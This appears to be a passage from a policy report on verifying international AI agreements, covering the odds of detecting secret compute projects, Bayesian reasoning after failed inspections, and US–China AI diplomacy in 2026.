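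That is a good reason for a government to hesitate before cheating, but it does not make detection likely. Suppose 3,000 people know about a project and each has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 95%. If each person's chance is 0.01%, it falls to 26%. The secrecy of China's lithography project, which has thousands of engineers, suggests the lower rate is not absurd for a closely guarded state project, although foreign intelligence agencies may have known about the project before the press did.

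Several methods together can find more than any one of them. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of finding an undeclared project, the chance that at least one finds it is 78%. If the same secrecy can defeat all three, that chance may be little better than 40%. Koopmanschap and Barten give no overall probability, partly because outsiders can't tell how much intelligence agencies can detect.

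### What it means to find nothing

A failed search is evidence against a secret project, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability of a project before the search, and d the probability that the search would find it. If there are no false alarms, then:

probability after finding nothing = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability that a secret project exists, p, is 10%, and the probability that a search would find it, d, is 80%. Out of 1,000 similar cases, 100 involve a secret project, and the search misses 20 of them. In the other 900 there is nothing to find. If a search finds nothing, the probability that a project exists is therefore 20 out of 920, or about 2%. If d is only 30%, the search misses 70 projects, and the probability is 70 out of 970, or about 7%.

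| Chance that a search would succeed | Starting from 10% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 31.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Two governments can agree on how good a search was and still disagree about how likely it is that an undeclared project exists. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting such a project finds nothing, a government that had put the likelihood at 10% may feel reassured, while one that had put it at 40% will still see a chance of about one in eight.

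An unsuccessful search is also stronger evidence against large projects than against small ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a large project, which the search would find 80% of the time, and a 5% chance of a small one, which it would find 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a large project falls to about 1%, but the chance of a small one is still 3.7%. More satellite images of the same kind won't reveal a site that is too small to recognise in them.

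False alarms matter more when a search finds something. If the search that detects 80% of projects also reports one in 5% of cases where none exists, a positive result raises the probability that a project exists from 10% to only 64%. Proposals therefore include *challenge inspections*, in which one country can demand a visit to a suspicious site in another.

### Whether verification is feasible soon

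Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many kinds of agreement is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", though they say the vast majority of the methods in their catalogue need years of research first. Both can be true because inspectors who can enter a building can often do without the missing technology. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system for countries with little trust in each other. According to the paper, checking only totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model, would probably not be enough.

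Sceptics doubt that rivals would grant the access needed to check declarations. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in a War on the Rocks article, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check an agreement also exposes secrets. According to the article, some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally strong and could destroy each other. A country that hopes to gain a lasting monopoly from AI may have no similar reason for restraint.

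Experience with companies supports this doubt. Anthropic invited METR in and still withheld the architecture of its models, and a foreign government's inspectors would probably see less. But inspectors can count a company's chips without learning its algorithms, and limit network traffic without reading any code. Governments could therefore reach an agreement about the number and location of chips fairly soon if they wanted one. An agreement about what those chips train would need either much more intrusive access or technology that is still years away. Small hidden projects would remain possible under either agreement.

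### What the United States and China have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, and the quoted terms include no inspections, exchange of chip data or other verification.

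An incident channel is a form of disclosure, since each government decides what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set one up, the US and China would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could make each country's test results easier to interpret, but only if that country disclosed them.

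Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account, in which Xi said more generally that the countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. Even a written promise would be difficult to verify with the methods above, because neither chip counts nor power readings show whether a person approved a military decision.

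The United States can take some steps without China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Enforcing this could produce better records of who rents which chips, but it also gives customers a new reason to hide their identity.

VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
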